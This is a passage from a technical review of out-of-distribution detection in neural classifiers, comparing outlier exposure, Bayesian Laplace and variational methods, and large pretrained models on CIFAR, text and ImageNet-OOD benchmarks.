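A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. In Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments, outlier exposure slightly worsened the calibration of ordinary networks, raising ECE from 10.0% to 13.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.3% to 15.0% on CIFAR-100. With a Laplace approximation and the exposure likelihood, ECE was 8.8% on CIFAR-10 and 4.4% on CIFAR-100.

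This is clearer evidence of a Bayesian benefit than the detection results, because the spread of the weights reduces a single network's overconfidence. But Kristiadi and colleagues also tuned the prior variance of the Laplace approximation to give accurate probabilities on validation images, and they did no comparable tuning for the ordinary networks. The ensemble was even better calibrated, at 4.5% and 1.9%, without training on outliers.

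On CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise, snow and other corruptions, the Laplace and variational networks trained on outliers were generally better calibrated than the ordinary exposure network. On severe corruptions, their calibration was competitive with the ensemble's. The none-class likelihood, which was best for detection, was less well calibrated than the other three likelihoods.

### Text

For text, Kristiadi and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on film reviews labelled by sentiment (SST) and on questions labelled by type (TREC). The test outliers came from collections of image captions, translations and sentence pairs.

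| Method | SST: outliers accepted | SST: accuracy | TREC: outliers accepted | TREC: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 100% | 78.1% | 96.3% | 76.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 0% | 78.6% | 0% | 68.8% |
| Laplace, no outliers | 100% | 78.0% | 96.4% | 75.9% |
| Laplace, none class | 0% | 78.0% | 0% | 43.4% |
| Laplace, soft labels | 95.3% | 69.2% | 0.8% | 45.0% |
| Laplace, mixed labels | 84.6% | 48.9% | 0% | 55.8% |
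| Laplace, exposure likelihood | 0% | 78.5% | 0% | 68.1% |

The none class had excellent detection scores, but its accuracy on TREC fell by more than 30 points, so most of its answers to ordinary questions were wrong. Mixed labels reduced accuracy on the film reviews to about the level of random guessing. The exposure likelihood avoided these failures but did no better than plain outlier exposure. The test also can't separate the better methods, because error rates were so close to 0% or 100%.

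### The choice of training outliers

Both groups mostly used ImageNet photographs as training outliers, which cover a wide range of objects and scenes. To test how much this variety matters, Kristiadi and colleagues repeated their experiments with synthetic outliers. They scrambled the pixels of the training images, blurred the result and rescaled its contrast, which produces smooth patches of colour. The table shows the percentage of outliers accepted by a CIFAR-10 network with a Laplace approximation. The networks in the last two columns have a none class.

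| Test outliers | No training outliers | Smooth noise | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform noise | 92.8 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| House numbers | 35.5 | 6.6 | 12.7 |
| Classrooms | 53.8 | 48.9 | 17.5 |
| Clothing | 43.2 | 40.2 | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.4 | 59.3 | 59.6 |

Training on smooth noise was enough for the network to detect other noise and house numbers, but it hardly helped with classrooms or clothing. The network's published average, 26.4%, matches the average of these five results and a sixth result of zero, which appears to come from smooth noise of the kind used in training. Without the sixth result, the average is worse, at 31.7%.

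Training on one kind of noise could make another kind harder to detect. The last-layer variational network accepted 14% of uniform noise images before any outlier training, and all of them after training on smooth noise with a none class. Training on smooth noise with soft labels sometimes failed completely. On CIFAR-100, it left the variational network with 1% accuracy, the same as random guessing.

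Li and colleagues returned to the same problem in 2025 with a deliberately narrow outlier set. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and added a third output for outliers, which they trained on cups and skyscrapers. They tested it on the remaining classes. The extra output detected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

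This experiment exaggerates the problem because it uses only two classes of outlier, far fewer than anyone would use in practice. The failure on CIFAR-100 images in the tables above suggests that a large collection of outliers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues call an extra class the most natural way to correct the design of a classifier, but they add that its examples must represent the outliers that will appear later. They regard this as unrealistic for a self-driving car.

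In another experiment, they looked for the features that best separate ordinary images from outliers. They took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and kept the 32 directions in its feature space along which ImageNet and one outlier set vary most. This improved detection of that set but made detection of textures and wildlife photographs much worse. So a method that relies on features learned from one set of outliers can discard information it needs to detect another.

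Li and colleagues did not test a Bayesian network trained on outliers. Their result for the extra class should largely apply to one, because Bayes' rule adds no information about hamsters beyond what the labelled images provide. A Bayesian network could still do better if its sampled networks classified a hamster differently, some as a porcupine and others as an outlier. Results with the cyclical sampler give little reason to expect this, since adding a none class barely changed its detection of CIFAR-100 images.

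### Accuracy when only the appearance changes

Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate on inputs like the crayon cat. Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with the exposure loss at its usual weight of 0.5. The training outliers came from Tiny ImageNet, a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs. Exposure improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes, though not on MNIST digits, which look very different from photographs. But it cut accuracy on shifted versions of the ten original classes by over 10%, averaged over three training runs.

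The shifted images came from STL-10, CINIC-10 and a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 consist of ImageNet photographs, so their cats and trucks come from the same source as the training outliers. A network may have learned to be uncertain about images that look like ImageNet photographs, whatever they show. That would explain some of the loss on these two datasets, but not on the corrupted images, which are altered CIFAR-10 test images.

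The accompanying drop in accuracy on ordinary test images is unusual. Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 95.2% accurate without outlier exposure, and adding it changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. In Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.6%. The drop on shifted images might therefore be smaller with other training settings, but neither group published accuracy on shifted images.

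A Bayesian version of the exposure loss would probably have the same problem. If a likelihood term favours uniform predictions on a varied set of photographs, it does so in every sampled network, and averaging those networks does not restore the lost information about the class. Even without training on outliers, the nearly exact posterior described earlier was less accurate than deep ensembles on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

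Other likelihoods might do less harm. A none class doesn't penalise a network for ranking "cat" above the other classes, so ignoring the "none" output could recover the correct answer. An undefined label barely penalises a 70/30 prediction. These predictions come from the formulas and may not hold in practice, since the formulas don't predict the none class's collapse on TREC.

### Large pretrained models

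The experiments by Wang and Aitchison and by Kristiadi and colleagues used small networks and images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. Larger models learn more varied features, which could make training on outliers less necessary. Li and colleagues measured how well 14 image models detect outliers without such training. They used ImageNet as the ordinary data, scored each image by its highest class probability, and set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images. At that threshold, the models also accepted an average of 66.5% of outliers.

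Scale helped, but models still accepted many outliers. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the usual thousand ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 accepted 77% of outliers. The largest model, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, is a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. It accepted 56%, or 45% when scored by its largest logit.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much training on outliers could add. They trained a linear classifier on each pretrained model's features, using examples of both ordinary images and the outliers it would have to detect. Even with the largest model, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on those features. That claim is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the images better, and outlier exposure can change the features themselves. Still, the result suggests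 that adding a Bayesian last layer to a fixed pretrained model would not solve the problem, even with ideal training outliers.

Pretraining can itself expose a model to outliers. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that detection of ImageNet-OOD jumped for the strongest models that had pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although their accuracy on ImageNet hardly differed from that of similar models. The ImageNet-OOD photographs come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that labels them with their real classes. These models had therefore learned from the outliers under correct labels, without needing a uniform label, a none class or an undefined one. This overlap also makes ImageNet-OOD a poor test of how they respond to something new.
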